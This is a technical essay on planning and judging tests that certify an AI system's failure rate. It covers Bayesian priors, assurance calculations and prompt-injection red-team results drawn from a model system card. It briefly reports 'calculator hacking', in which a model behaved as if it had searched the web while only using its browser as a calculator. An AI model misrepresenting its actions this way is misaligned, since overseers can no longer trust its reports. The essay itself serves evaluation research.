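The empty-data check catches only the worst priors. A prior that puts half its probability at zero and spreads the rest uniformly gives the system a 50.5% chance of meeting the threshold before any trials, which is well below 95%, yet the system passes after only 16 clean trials. A better check is to calculate how many clean trials a prior requires and compare that number with the uniform prior's 298. If the gap is large, the certifier can ask what evidence justifies it.

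Recomputing a prior's probabilities also catches errors. Wilson and Farrow state that their sceptical prior gives a probability of 5% at their target, but the parameters they print give 3.3%. They also tried a mixture whose two parts were meant to give the generator a 75% and a 25% chance of meeting the target, but the printed parameters give 93% and 47%. This may help explain why the mixture needed only 222 trials for 50% assurance, fewer than the classical test.

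### Conservative Bayesian inference

A certifier that writes down a complete prior has to give a probability to every range of failure rates, including many about which it has no opinion. When the data contain few or no failures, these invented probabilities can decide the result. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore give the parameters of their priors as ranges and report the full range of resulting posteriors. Under this approach, a certifier that treated both 5% priors in the table above as possible would need 437 trials, the number required under the harsher prior.

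Conservative Bayesian inference goes further and considers every possible distribution, not only betas. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to self-driving cars. The assessor states only what it can justify, for example a probability w that the failure rate is no higher than some goal ε, where ε is stricter than the threshold. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim.

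When the test is clean, the worst prior has only two points. The probability w, which must lie somewhere between 0 and ε, goes to ε itself, because clean trials favour that rate least. The remaining 1 − w could lie anywhere above ε. It goes just above the threshold θ0, where the system breaks the limit but is as likely as possible to produce a clean run. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior confidence that the system meets the threshold:

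w(1 − ε)^n / [w(1 − ε)^n + (1 − w)(1 − θ0)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the number of clean trials. For the 1% threshold in the running example, the results are:

| Stated probability of meeting the goal (w) | Clean trials if the goal is 0.1% | Clean trials if the goal is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 83 | 149 |
| 50% | 326 | 585 |
| 10% | 569 | 1,021 |
| 1% | 834 | 1,497 |

The conservative method can require less testing than the uniform prior if the assessor starts with strong evidence. Zhao and colleagues found the same for cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a classical analysis required 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers needed 69 million. An assessor who was only 10% confident of this needed 476 million.

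The method gives no finite number of trials if the certifier states only the probability that the system meets the threshold. Suppose that probability is 5% and the threshold is 1%. The worst prior consistent with this belief puts 5% of its probability at exactly 1% and 95% just above it, and no test can distinguish the two rates. The same belief led to 293 trials with one beta prior and 437 with another because each beta prior added assumptions about how the probability is spread. To use the method, a certifier has to justify some confidence in a rate well below the threshold.

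A single failure can greatly increase the number of trials required. With 90% prior confidence that the system meets a goal of 0.1%, the certifier needs 83 trials if none fail. If one fails, the worst prior puts that 90% at the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible instead of at the goal, because a failure is strong evidence against a near-perfect system. If that minimum is one in 100,000, the certifier needs 764 trials. If the assessor sets no minimum, no number of trials is enough, because the 90% could have been at zero, which the failure rules out.

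### How much the uniform prior assumes

Salako and Muhammad measured the gap between the two approaches for software that acts only on demand, such as a nuclear plant's protection system. They chose three claims about future operation: a 99.0% probability that the next 46 demands would all succeed, 90.2% for the next 500, and 82.2% for the next 1,000. Under a uniform prior, each claim requires 4,602 demands without a failure. The conservative method requires 46,861, 49,322 and 51,882, respectively.

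The conservative assessor in this comparison assigns the same probability as the uniform prior to each of three ranges: one in a million to failure rates up to one in a million, 99 in a million to rates from there up to one in 10,000, and the rest to higher rates. The assessor doesn't specify how the probability is distributed within each range. For the first claim, the worst distribution puts all of the top range's 99.99% at a failure rate of about 1 in 4,200. A system with that rate would often complete a few thousand demands without failing. The uniform prior spreads the same 99.99% across all the rates up to 100%, so a few thousand demands without a failure remove nearly all of it.

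Those figures concern runs of future successes, so the tenfold gap doesn't carry over directly to a limit on θ. The running example allows a similar comparison. If the certifier keeps only one fact from the uniform prior, the 0.1% probability that θ is at most 0.1%, the conservative method requires 1,089 clean trials instead of the 298 required with the full uniform prior. The uniform prior gives the system a low probability of meeting the threshold, but because it spreads probability evenly over θ, clean trials raise that probability easily.

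All these calculations assume independent trials, although *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to correlated ones.

### Whether anyone has to believe the worst prior

Nobody thinks that a piece of software almost certainly has a failure rate of exactly 1 in 4,200 demands. If a posterior is supposed to express what someone should believe after seeing the evidence, it seems odd to derive it from a prior that no one holds.

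Salako and Muhammad accept that the assessor's beliefs are the constraints, not the worst prior, which shows how little those constraints can justify by themselves. An assessor who finds the result absurd can state another belief, provided there is evidence for it. Suppose the certifier is 50% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, which leads to 326 trials. It then adds that there is a 40% chance of a rate above 5%. This seemingly unfavorable belief lowers the requirement to 149 trials, because systems that bad are easy to catch and only 10% of the probability can now sit just above the threshold. As the assessor adds more such beliefs, the result approaches that of an ordinary prior.

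Winkler and colleagues object to any deliberate caution, arguing that it is better to be candid than conservative. Their example is Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had recorded about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. The rule of three gives a cautious upper bound on the test's false-positive rate. Using that bound lowered the probability that she had the disorder to 1.8%, from 5.3% under their honest estimate of the rate.

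Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that no prior is the worst for every purpose, and that a prior that is conservative for one claim can be dangerously optimistic for another. A certifier with a single pass-or-fail claim can avoid that mistake by finding the worst prior for that claim. It would have to repeat the search if someone wanted to reuse the result for another purpose, such as estimating the number of harmful responses expected in a year.

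A conservative analysis prior can also count caution twice. The loss ratio of 19 behind the 95% requirement already allows for the harm of a wrong pass, provided the certifier's probabilities express what it believes. If the certifier applies the same 95% to a worst-case posterior, it acts as though a wrong pass were even worse, without stating how much worse. That may be acceptable if the analysis prior is a convention for deciding cases rather than a belief, but the developer has to run the extra trials either way. A certifier that prefers a smooth prior could still run the conservative calculation alongside it. In the running example, the uniform prior requires 298 trials and the conservative calculation requires 1,089. The gap shows how much the smaller number depends on the shape of the uniform prior, which the certifier should be able to defend.

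## Setting the developer's design prior

A developer can build its design prior from internal tests, earlier models and engineers' hunches. The prior only has to forecast well, so deliberate caution makes it worse just as wishful thinking does. (What a developer believes and what it tells the certifier may differ.)

### Asking engineers about failures

Few engineers could say which values of a and b describe their beliefs. Wilson and Farrow therefore describe the distribution by its mean, μ, and its "prior sample size", m, which is the sum of a and b:

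a = m × μ and b = m × (1 − μ)

An engineer can set both the mean and the prior sample size by imagining 10,000 trials and estimating how many failures they expect on average and what number the failures have only a 5% chance of exceeding. Ten expected failures means a mean of 0.1%. With that mean, a 5% threshold of 30 failures gives a prior sample size of about 1,000, as in the running example's Beta(1, 999). A threshold of 20 gives about 3,600, and a threshold of 40 gives about 450.

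The imaginary test should be large, as Wilson and Farrow advise, so that the answer reflects uncertainty about the rate and not random variation in the test results. Under Beta(1, 999), the true rate has a 5.0% chance of exceeding 0.3%, and 10,000 trials have a 5.2% chance of producing more than 30 failures, so asking about the number of failures is nearly the same as asking about the rate. With 300 trials the two questions would be very different, because even an engineer who knew that the rate was exactly 0.1% would give a 74% chance to no failures and a 22% chance to one.

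The word "expect" is ambiguous because this prior is skewed. Its mean corresponds to 10 failures but its median to 7, and half of its probability lies between 3 and 14. For a second example, about pressure vessels, Wilson and Farrow propose asking for the median and quartiles, which avoids the ambiguity. An engineer who meant 10 as the median, and would still be surprised by more than 30, has a prior closer to Beta(1.8, 1,470), with a mean of 0.12%.

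It also helps to tell the engineer what the prior implies. For example, Beta(1, 999) implies an even chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 trials. If that sounds wrong to the engineer, at least one of their answers needs changing.

### Learning from earlier models

A developer that has tested several models can estimate the prior from their results using a hierarchical model, which lets the failure rate differ between them. The simplest approach, adding up all the failures and all the trials, treats every model as having the same rate. In the hierarchical model, each earlier model i has its own rate θi, drawn from a common Beta(a, b), and its number of failures in ni trials is binomial with that rate. The new model's rate is another draw from the same Beta(a, b), so the earlier results give information about it only through a and b.

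Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains suitable data. One test measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, or 8,000 attempts per model. Anthropic gives percentages, but with a known denominator they convert to counts. These are the results with extended thinking switched on and no added safeguards:

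| Model | Successful attempts out of 8,000 | Rate | Scenarios broken out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 562 | 7.03% | 23 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36 | 0.45% | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 0.31% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45 | 0.56% | 13 |

Suppose that Anthropic had wanted a design prior for Opus 5 using only the other three models. Their rates have a mean of 2.6% and a standard deviation of 3.8%. The variance of a beta distribution is μ(1 − μ)/(m + 1), so matching it to the data gives

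m = 0.026 × 0.974 / 0.038² − 1 ≈ 16

Calculated from unrounded figures, the design prior is roughly Beta(0.42, 15.8). The rates for the three models differ so much that 24,000 attempts on them give a prior equivalent to about 16 trials on the fourth, Opus 5. The prior gives a 49% chance of a rate of at most 1%, and Opus 5's actual rate falls at about the 39th percentile. If the developer had pooled the counts, it would have predicted a rate of 2.6% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and Opus 5's actual rate would have been about twenty standard deviations from that prediction.

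Even Beta(0.42, 15.8) understates the uncertainty, since three models are too few to estimate a and b precisely. Wilson and Farrow account for this by putting distributions on the mean and the prior sample size. For a diesel generator, they centred these distributions on a failure rate of 2.5% and a sample size of 200. A computer then updates the distributions on the earlier results, draws many pairs of values from them, and draws one failure rate from the beta distribution that each pair defines. The collected rates form the design prior. Records from 63 similar generators narrowed it enough to reduce the number of trials needed.

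*Using Prior Studies to Design Experiments* (You, 2026) instead estimates the common distribution from past studies and treats it as known, as matching the mean and variance did above. The paper proves that the resulting design approaches the best possible one as the number of past studies grows. Three models are far too few to rely on that result, so a developer with a short history should use the version with distributions on μ and m.

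Counts near zero create a different problem, because they give little information about how much failure rates vary from model to model. On 300 election-related prompts that models should refuse, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had no failures through the API, while Claude Fable 5 had two. These results suggest that the rates are low, but any estimate of how much they vary will depend largely on the developer's initial beliefs about that variation.

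Some of the card's percentages can't be turned into counts. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each and reports a refusal rate of 89.00% for Opus 5, but no whole number of refusals out of 610 runs gives that percentage. An outsider would need the number of runs graded and the number of refusals for each prompt.

Counts per prompt matter because attempts on one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. In the card's computer-use test, all 15 successful attacks on Opus 5 with thinking came from one scenario out of 14. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own beta prior, updates it with repeated responses and then combines the results. This keeps a single weak scenario from being mistaken for a small weakness everywhere. But with a uniform prior on each of the 14 scenarios, the estimated average failure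 rate is 1.03%, compared with 0.54% in the raw data, because the priors add 14 imaginary failures to the 15 real ones. A hierarchical prior across scenarios would reduce this effect.

### When the new model is different

The hierarchical model assumes that, before testing, the developer has no reason to expect the new model's rate to be higher or lower than the others'. This assumption, called exchangeability, is doubtful for the models in the table. The attacker had been optimised against an earlier set of models, so if Opus 4.8 was among them, its 7.03% rate partly reflects how well the attacks fitted it. New training methods can also change a rate substantially, and new tools give a model new ways to fail.

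OpenAI's production data show roughly how far failure rates move from one model to the next. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured how often four successive GPT-5 models misbehaved in ChatGPT conversations. Across nine kinds of disallowed content and three changes of model, the rate at least doubled or halved in 8 of 27 cases. It more than tripled in four of those eight, though two of the four concerned extremism, where a handful of conversations can change the rate severalfold.

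A developer that doubts exchangeability should widen its prior, but the obvious way to do so, cutting the prior sample size while keeping the mean fixed, makes the developer more optimistic. Suppose it keeps the mean of Beta(1, 999) at 0.1% and cuts the prior sample size from 1,000 to 100. The new prior, Beta(0.1, 99.9), puts more probability on high failure rates, but because the mean is unchanged, most of the probability must lie close to zero. The median falls from 0.07% to about six in a million, and the assurance of the plan (300, 0) rises from 77% to 87%.

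The power prior described earlier avoids this because it discounts the old data and leaves the initial prior unchanged. Beta(1, 999) is what a uniform prior becomes after 998 clean trials. If each of those trials counts as a tenth of a trial, the result is Beta(1, 100.8), and the plan's assurance drops to 25%. Which result is sensible depends on what the developer would believe without the old data. A uniform prior is far too pessimistic for most chatbots.

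A mixture is usually easier to defend. The developer might put 80% of its weight on Beta(1, 999), for the case where the new model resembles its predecessors, and 20% on Beta(1, 99), for the case where it doesn't. The probability of meeting the 1% threshold then falls from 99.996% to 92.6%, and the assurance of the plan falls from 77% to 66%. The developer can base the 20% on how often its past releases departed sharply from the model before. You lists mixtures and power priors among the tools that clinical statisticians use to build priors from history.

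### Rates too low to count

For rare behaviour, even a large internal test may yield no cases to fit a prior to. OpenAI had five successive models write a new final reply to roughly 100,000 public conversations. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once, as the rule of three implies. At a tenth of that rate, it would have had about a three-in-four chance of not appearing at all.

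Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the probability that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that draws ten refusals in a row might still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. When a model answers a huge number of queries, much of the risk comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a small test is unlikely to include them.

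Their method estimates these missing queries from the worst ones in the test. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for high scores the share of queries above a given score follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln P(score > ψ) ≈ k − s × ψ

The researchers fit k and s to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to find the score that only, say, one query in 100,000 would exceed.

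They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3 and 3.5 models. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries. They also forecast the chance of at least one bad response in up to 500,000 queries. Starting from 1,000 queries, those forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 20.

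A developer can turn the last kind of forecast into a failure rate. If the chance of at least one failure in n queries is R, the failure rate is θ = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/n). A forecast of 1% for 100,000 queries means a rate of about one in ten million. If that forecast is off by a factor of 20, the rate could be as low as one in 200 million or as high as one in 450,000. The design prior should be at least that wide, since 20 is only the average miss.

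The tests extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and the large and small sets of queries came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues note that real attackers may adapt to the model. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which can be calculated from the model's token probabilities. Estimating the probability of any useful answer took at least 100 sampled responses per query. In a smaller experiment that did this, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

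*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that computes a lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt. The bound is certain, unlike an extrapolation, but it covers much less. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities along its branch. The algorithm searches the tree for harmful responses and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The true probability of harm can't be lower than this total, because the unexplored branches can only add to it.

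To find harmful branches quickly, the search follows a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful responses from harmless ones. If that direction guides the search poorly, the search finds less and the bound is weaker, but it still holds. The bound is "sound" in this sense, unlike a 95% confidence bound, which is wrong for up to one sample in twenty.

In tests on small open models, ordinary sampling with the same 1,000-token budget as the tree search found no harmful responses, so its lower bound was zero. The tree search usually gave a positive lower bound, but the highest was 1.3 in a million. The upper bounds still came from sampling and ranged from 4% to 28%. For a single prompt, the method might therefore show only that the probability of a harmful response is between one in a million and several per cent.

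That gap limits its use for a design prior, because a developer needs to know how high the failure rate might be, and a lower bound doesn't show that. Each bound also covers only one fixed prompt, and the search requires the model's token probabilities and activations. Nazeri and colleagues leave extending it to a distribution of prompts for future work. A positive bound does show that the failure rate is above zero under every protocol that can draw that prompt.

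### Checking the prior

Before spending money based on a design prior, a developer should check how assurance would change if the prior is too optimistic. One way is to recalculate assurance under a pessimistic design prior, built from the answers of the most worried engineer on the team. Unlike a sceptical analysis prior, a pessimistic design prior does not change the pass rule.

If the pessimist's mean is 0.3%, the design prior might be Beta(1, 332), and the plan (300, 0) has an assurance of 53% instead of 77%. An optimist with a mean of 0.05% and a prior of Beta(1, 1999) would get 87%. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting any one figure. With priors of this shape, the plan gives at least 70% assurance as long as the mean is below about 0.14%, so the engineers only need to agree on whether the mean is above or below that value.

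The most convincing check is a record of past predictions. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. They used this method to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, and fixed the forecasts after its release but before looking at the outcomes. Across three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

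Fifteen of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were within a factor of two of the real rate. The other five were all too low, three of them by more than a factor of three. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay and the live product, and they have since fixed some of those differences.

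A developer can compare such a record with the shape of its own prior. Beta(1, 999) gives a 14% chance that the true rate is more than twice the mean and a 5% chance that it is more than three times the mean. In the GPT-5.4 record, the corresponding shares were 25% and 15%. Twenty forecasts are too few to be sure, but they suggest that a prior of this shape may put too little probability on the high failure rates at which a system fails certification.

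Williams and colleagues also compared the forecasts with a baseline that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts were closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better overall on the score chosen in advance. In the 11 cases where a rate changed by at least half, the replay forecast was closer in 8. A developer with little time could therefore start from the previous model's rate and focus on judging whether the new release will change it. Replay forecasts behaviour in ordinary use, so if the certifier's protocol consists of attacks, the developer needs a record of predictions about attacks.

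## Calculating assurance and choosing the number of trials

Once the parties have settled both priors, calculating the number of trials takes three steps:

1. For each number of trials n, find c, the largest number of failures that still satisfies the pass rule under the analysis prior.
2. Calculate the probability of at most c failures in n trials under the design prior. This is the assurance of the plan (n, c).
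3. Choose the smallest n whose assurance reaches the developer's target.

The second step has an exact answer if the design prior is a beta distribution. Averaging the binomial formula over Beta(a, b) gives the beta-binomial distribution:

P(Y = y) = C(n, y) × B(a + y, b + n − y) / B(a, b)

B is the beta function, which most statistical software includes. Adding these probabilities from y = 0 to y = c gives the assurance. When a is 1, as in the running example, the sum collapses to something a pocket calculator can handle:

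Assurance = 1 − [n/(n + b)] × [(n − 1)/(n + b − 1)] × … × [(n − c)/(n + b − c)]

For the plan (627, 2) and the design prior Beta(1, 999), the product is 627/1,626 × 626/1,625 × 625/1,624, or 5.7%. The assurance is therefore 94.3%.

### The running example

The plans below were derived earlier from the certifier's uniform prior. The power column gives power at a failure rate of exactly 0.1%, the mean of the design prior.

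| Trials (n) | Failures allowed (c) | Power if θ is 0.1% | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298 | 0 | 74.2% | 77.0% |
| 472 | 1 | 91.8% | 89.7% |
| 627 | 2 | 97.4% | 94.3% |
| 772 | 3 | 99.2% | 96.4% |

A developer that wants a 90% chance of passing would run 472 trials if it planned by power and 627 if it planned by assurance. The methods differ less than the gap of 155 trials suggests, because 472 trials give an assurance only 0.3 percentage points below the target. With a target of 89%, both methods would give 472 trials.

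The two columns still differ because averaging over the design prior lowers the probability of passing. The prior gives a 5% chance to failure rates above 0.3%, and at 0.3% the plan (472, 1) passes only 59% of the time. Rates below 0.1% can't offset this, because the plan already passes 92% of the time at 0.1% and lower rates can add at most 8 percentage points.

In the first row, averaging has the opposite effect. A plan that allows no failures rejects a system with a failure rate of 0.1% about a quarter of the time, so a lower rate makes a system much more likely to pass. At the design prior's median rate of 0.07%, the plan passes a system 81% of the time. Rufibach (2023), in *Assurance in drug development*, says that assurance is lower than power for the priors common in drug trials, provided power is at least 50%. That result applies to symmetric priors, but the design prior here is heavily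 skewed. Still, as he advises, people used to seeing 80% or 90% power need to recalibrate before they judge an assurance figure.

Power can also require a much larger sample than assurance if the planner assumes a higher failure rate. At an assumed rate of 0.5%, 90% power requires about 2,550 trials. *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* (Wilson, 2022) gives an example from a trial of a programme for stroke patients with incontinence. The trial needed 350 patients in 50 groups for 80% power at the smallest benefit worth detecting, but only 200 patients for 80% assurance, because the design prior made a larger benefit likely.

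### The saw-tooth curve

Adding trials without raising the number of allowed failures lowers assurance, just as it lowers power. Assurance therefore follows a sawtooth pattern as n increases. It falls from 77.0% at 298 trials to 68.0% at 471, then jumps to 89.7% at 472, where the certifier starts to allow one failure. It falls again to 85.2% at 626 trials and jumps to 94.3% at 627.

The documentation for the statistics package SAS shows the same pattern in power. In its example, an airline tests whether a new schedule has cut the share of flights arriving late below 30%. If the true share is now 20%, power is 80.4% with 119 flights, 76.2% with 122 and 81.2% with 123. It stays above 80% only with 130 or more flights.

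The SAS example also shows that power peaks at the same sample sizes whatever the true failure rate is, because the peaks depend only on the pass mark. Assurance is an average of power over failure rates, so it peaks at those sample sizes too. Every developer that faces this certifier should therefore choose among 298, 472, 627, 772 and the later peaks, whatever its design prior, and the first step of the algorithm can skip the sample sizes in between.

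Round numbers of trials and ready-made test sets usually miss the peaks in assurance. AdvBench, one of the suites that Kaur audited, has 520 prompts. If those prompts were a fair sample for the protocol, running all of them would give an assurance of 88.3%, but running a random 472 would give 89.7%. The software for *A Modified Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (2018) makes this kind of adjustment automatically, and in one example trims a maximum of 30 samples to 28. The parties have to choose before the test which prompts to drop.

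Assurance drops much more when the number of trials falls just short of a peak than when it slightly exceeds one. Suppose the developer plans 627 trials and a server error spoils one of them. The certifier can then allow only one failure, and assurance drops from 94.3% to 85.2%. Planning 637 trials instead gives an assurance of 94.1%, so ten spare trials lower assurance by only 0.2 percentage points. The parties should agree beforehand how to treat spoiled trials, or the developer could be tempted to find faults in the ones that went badly.

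### When there is no formula

Simulation can estimate assurance when there is no convenient formula, as with some design priors and with models in which related trials tend to fail together. A computer draws a failure rate from the design prior, generates the results of one imaginary test at that rate, and applies the certifier's analysis to them. It repeats this many times, and the share of imaginary tests that pass is an estimate of the assurance. Pan and Banerjee divide their algorithm into a design stage, which generates the data, and an analysis stage, which evaluates them. They later released software for such calculations, described in *bayesassurance* (2023).

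The estimate is noisy, which matters when the true assurance is close to the target. With 1,000 imaginary tests, the standard error is about one percentage point when assurance is near 90%. The plan (472, 1), whose true assurance is 89.7%, would appear to reach the 90% target about two times in five. Reducing the standard error to half the gap between the plan's true assurance and the target would take about 47,000 imaginary tests.

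Wilson and Farrow's method for yes-or-no tests avoids much of this noise. They simulate only the failure rate, calculate the exact binomial probability of passing at each simulated rate, and average the results. For the plan (298, 0), this takes less than a fifth as many draws to reach the same precision.

If the certifier's posterior has no formula either, the computer must run a second loop inside the first to simulate a posterior for every imaginary test. Wilson measured the time and accuracy of this method on an example in which the right sample size was 80. With 1,000 draws in each loop, one calculation took about a minute and gave the right answer 55% of the time. With 10,000 in each, it took 86 minutes and was right 95% of the time. The quickest reliable method was to run the 1,000-draw version 35 times and take the most common answer, which took just over half an hour.

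Several methods reduce this computation. In a follow-up to Wilson's paper, Aloufi, Wilson and colleagues (2025) replaced the inner loop with a mathematical approximation to the posterior. For yes-or-no outcomes, the approximation was as accurate as a long simulation and considerably faster. *Bayesian Design of Experiments in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2025) combines large-sample approximations with a machine-learning model for the same purpose.

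In their pressure-vessel example, Wilson and Farrow simulated 60 sample sizes 20 times each, fitted a smooth curve to the rough estimates, forced it to rise with n, and read off 32 vessels for 80% assurance. Those tests record how long each vessel lasts, so the pass mark is not a whole number of failures. For counted failures, a curve that can only rise would smooth out the saw-tooth, and using it might lead to a sample size where assurance dips.

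Simulation can also compare different kinds of design. Wilson and Farrow split their 32 vessels equally between two test pressures. When they let the split vary, 22 vessels were enough, with 20 at the lower pressure and two at the higher.

### The assurance ceiling

As O'Hagan's trial example showed, assurance can't exceed the design prior's probability that the product is good enough. It normally approaches that limit as the number of trials grows. *On the Limiting Behavior of the "Probability of Claiming Superiority" in a Bayesian Context* (Eaton, Muirhead and Soaita, 2013) gives general conditions for this convergence.

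The ceiling in the running example is 99.996%, too high to affect the plan. It is only 92.6% for the developer in the previous section who put 80% of its weight on Beta(1, 999) and 20% on Beta(1, 99), in case the new model turned out unlike its predecessors. That developer can't reach a target of 95% and needs about 3,020 trials to reach 90%, nearly five times as many as in the running example.

Most of those extra trials help only systems with failure rates just below the threshold. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% is almost certain to pass with 772 trials. One with a rate of 0.8% needs thousands of trials before the certifier can tell it from a system at 1%, and the doubtful developer can raise assurance from 85% to 90% only by running enough trials for more such systems to pass.

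### The diesel generator

Wilson and Farrow's example of a diesel generator with a target failure rate of at most 4% illustrates both the ceiling and its remedy. They compared three ways of judging the test: a classical significance test at the 5% level, a Bayesian analysis with a sceptical prior, and a Bayesian analysis with a mixture prior.

Under the manufacturer's design prior, the generator had an 80% chance of meeting the target. Reaching 50% assurance took 227, 279 and 222 tests respectively. 227 is at a peak of the saw-tooth because it is the smallest number of tests for which the classical analysis allows four failures.

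The 50% chance of passing partly reflects doubt about whether the generator meets the target. If it does, its chance of passing is a little over 60%.

Assurance approaches the 80% ceiling very slowly as the number of tests grows. It is 76.8% with 10,000 tests and 79.4% with 100,000. Even with 10,000 tests, the classical analysis passes a generator only if its observed failure rate is at most about 3.7%. Generators with true rates between 3.7% and 4% meet the target but usually do not pass, and the design prior assigns them a probability of a few per cent.

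Wilson and Farrow then added records from 63 generators of the same type at other American plants. Most of these generators had failed less than 3% of the time. The updated design prior had a mean failure rate of 1.0% and a median of 0.8%, and the ceiling on assurance rose to almost 100%. The numbers of tests needed for 50% assurance fell to 74, 141 and 78. If the manufacturer kept the original numbers of tests, its assurance would be 87% to 89%.

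Wilson and Farrow used the records only to update the design prior, so the three analyses required the same evidence to pass as before. The records gave the manufacturer more reason to expect success. A classical test with 74 trials allows no failures, and a generator with a failure rate of 0.8% passes it 55% of the time. Before seeing the records, the manufacturer had too little reason to believe its generator was that reliable.

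An AI developer's records may help much less. The design prior fitted earlier to three Claude models' prompt-injection results gave only a 49% chance that the failure rate is at most 1%, so a developer with that prior could not reach 50% assurance with any number of trials. The developer would do better to spend its money on finding out why its models differ so much, or on fixing the weak ones.

### Problems with assurance as a target

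The doubtful developer's choice between 772 and 3,020 trials illustrates the main objection to assurance, that a single figure mixes doubt about the system with weakness of the test. With the plan (298, 0), this developer has a 33% chance of failing. About 7 percentage points come from cases in which the system's failure rate is above the threshold and it ought to fail, and the other 26 from cases in which it meets the threshold but fails anyway. More trials can reduce only the second part, but a low assurance figure doesn't show how much each part contributes.

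In an example from Kunzmann and colleagues, a drug has a 51% chance of having a worthwhile effect. A trial that would detect such an effect 80% of the time has only a 41% chance of correctly finding one. Raising that chance to 50% requires a far larger trial, one that would detect the effect more than 98% of the time. A sponsor that sized trials this way would expose the most patients to the drugs it had the least confidence in. Running more prompts doesn't raise this ethical problem, but an expensive red-team campaign still raises the question of whether to buy more evidence or improve the system first.

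A second objection is that knowing less can raise assurance, as it did for the developer in the previous section that cut its prior sample size. In a drug-trial example from Rufibach, the design prior is centred on an effect too small to pass. Assurance is 29% if the prior carries as much information as 200 observed events, 33% if it carries as much as 100, and 37% if it carries as much as 50. When the prior is centred on a good effect, assurance falls over the same three priors, from 81% to 76% to 70%.

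The same thing happens in AI certification if a developer expects a failure rate of 2%, twice the threshold. With a firm prior worth 1,000 trials, Beta(20, 980), the plan (298, 0) has an assurance of 0.5%. With a vague prior worth 50 trials, Beta(1, 49), the assurance is 14%, because this prior gives more probability to failure rates well below 2%.

Both figures are correct as forecasts, but they become misleading when someone treats assurance as a score to maximise, for example when deciding how much internal testing to do. Rufibach warns drug companies against using assurance this way to size the smaller trial that comes before the main one. A developer that skips internal testing may keep a higher assurance than one that tests and finds problems, but skipping the tests doesn't make its system any better. The assurance of a fixed plan stays the same when averaged over all the results that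 internal testing might give. Internal testing helps because the developer can change the plan, or the system, when the results are bad.

The firm prior also shows that counting every pass as a success can hide false certifications. This prior gives the system only a 0.3% chance of meeting the threshold, so the assurance of 0.5% is above its ceiling. About 96% of the passes expected under this prior would be false certifications. A developer with a bad system could therefore report an assurance that comes almost entirely from false certifications.

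Rufibach also questions whether an average is the right summary. When the prior carries less information than the planned trial, as is usual in drug development, the possible values of power cluster near 0% and 100%. An assurance of 70% may then describe a trial that will either almost certainly succeed or almost certainly fail, and the sponsor doesn't know which.

### Better ways to choose a plan

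For the first problem, Kunzmann and colleagues recommend averaging power only over the cases in which the product is good enough. In AI certification, this is the assurance conditional on the system meeting the threshold:

P(pass | θ ≤ θ0) = P(pass and θ ≤ θ0) / P(θ ≤ θ0)

It has no ceiling below 100%, so the usual targets of 80% or 90% make sense for it. For the doubtful developer, the figures are:

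| Plan (n, c) | Assurance | Assurance if the system meets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| (298, 0) | 66.6% | 71.8% |
| (472, 1) | 78.1% | 84.3% |
| (627, 2) | 82.6% | 89.1% |
| (772, 3) | 84.8% | 91.5% |

A 90% target on the conditional figure requires 772 trials instead of about 3,020. The conditional figure leaves out the risk that the system is not good enough, so the developer should report the ceiling of 92.6% beside it for anyone deciding whether to pay for the test.

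Conditioning doesn't solve the problem with vague priors. For the developer that expects a failure rate of 2%, the conditional assurance of (298, 0) is 7% with the firm prior and 35% with the vague one. Kunzmann and colleagues likewise found that greater uncertainty in the prior can reduce the sample size their method recommends, because it puts more weight on very large effects that any trial would detect. The best protection is to show how assurance changes under several design priors, and to avoid choosing a prior because it gives a better figure.

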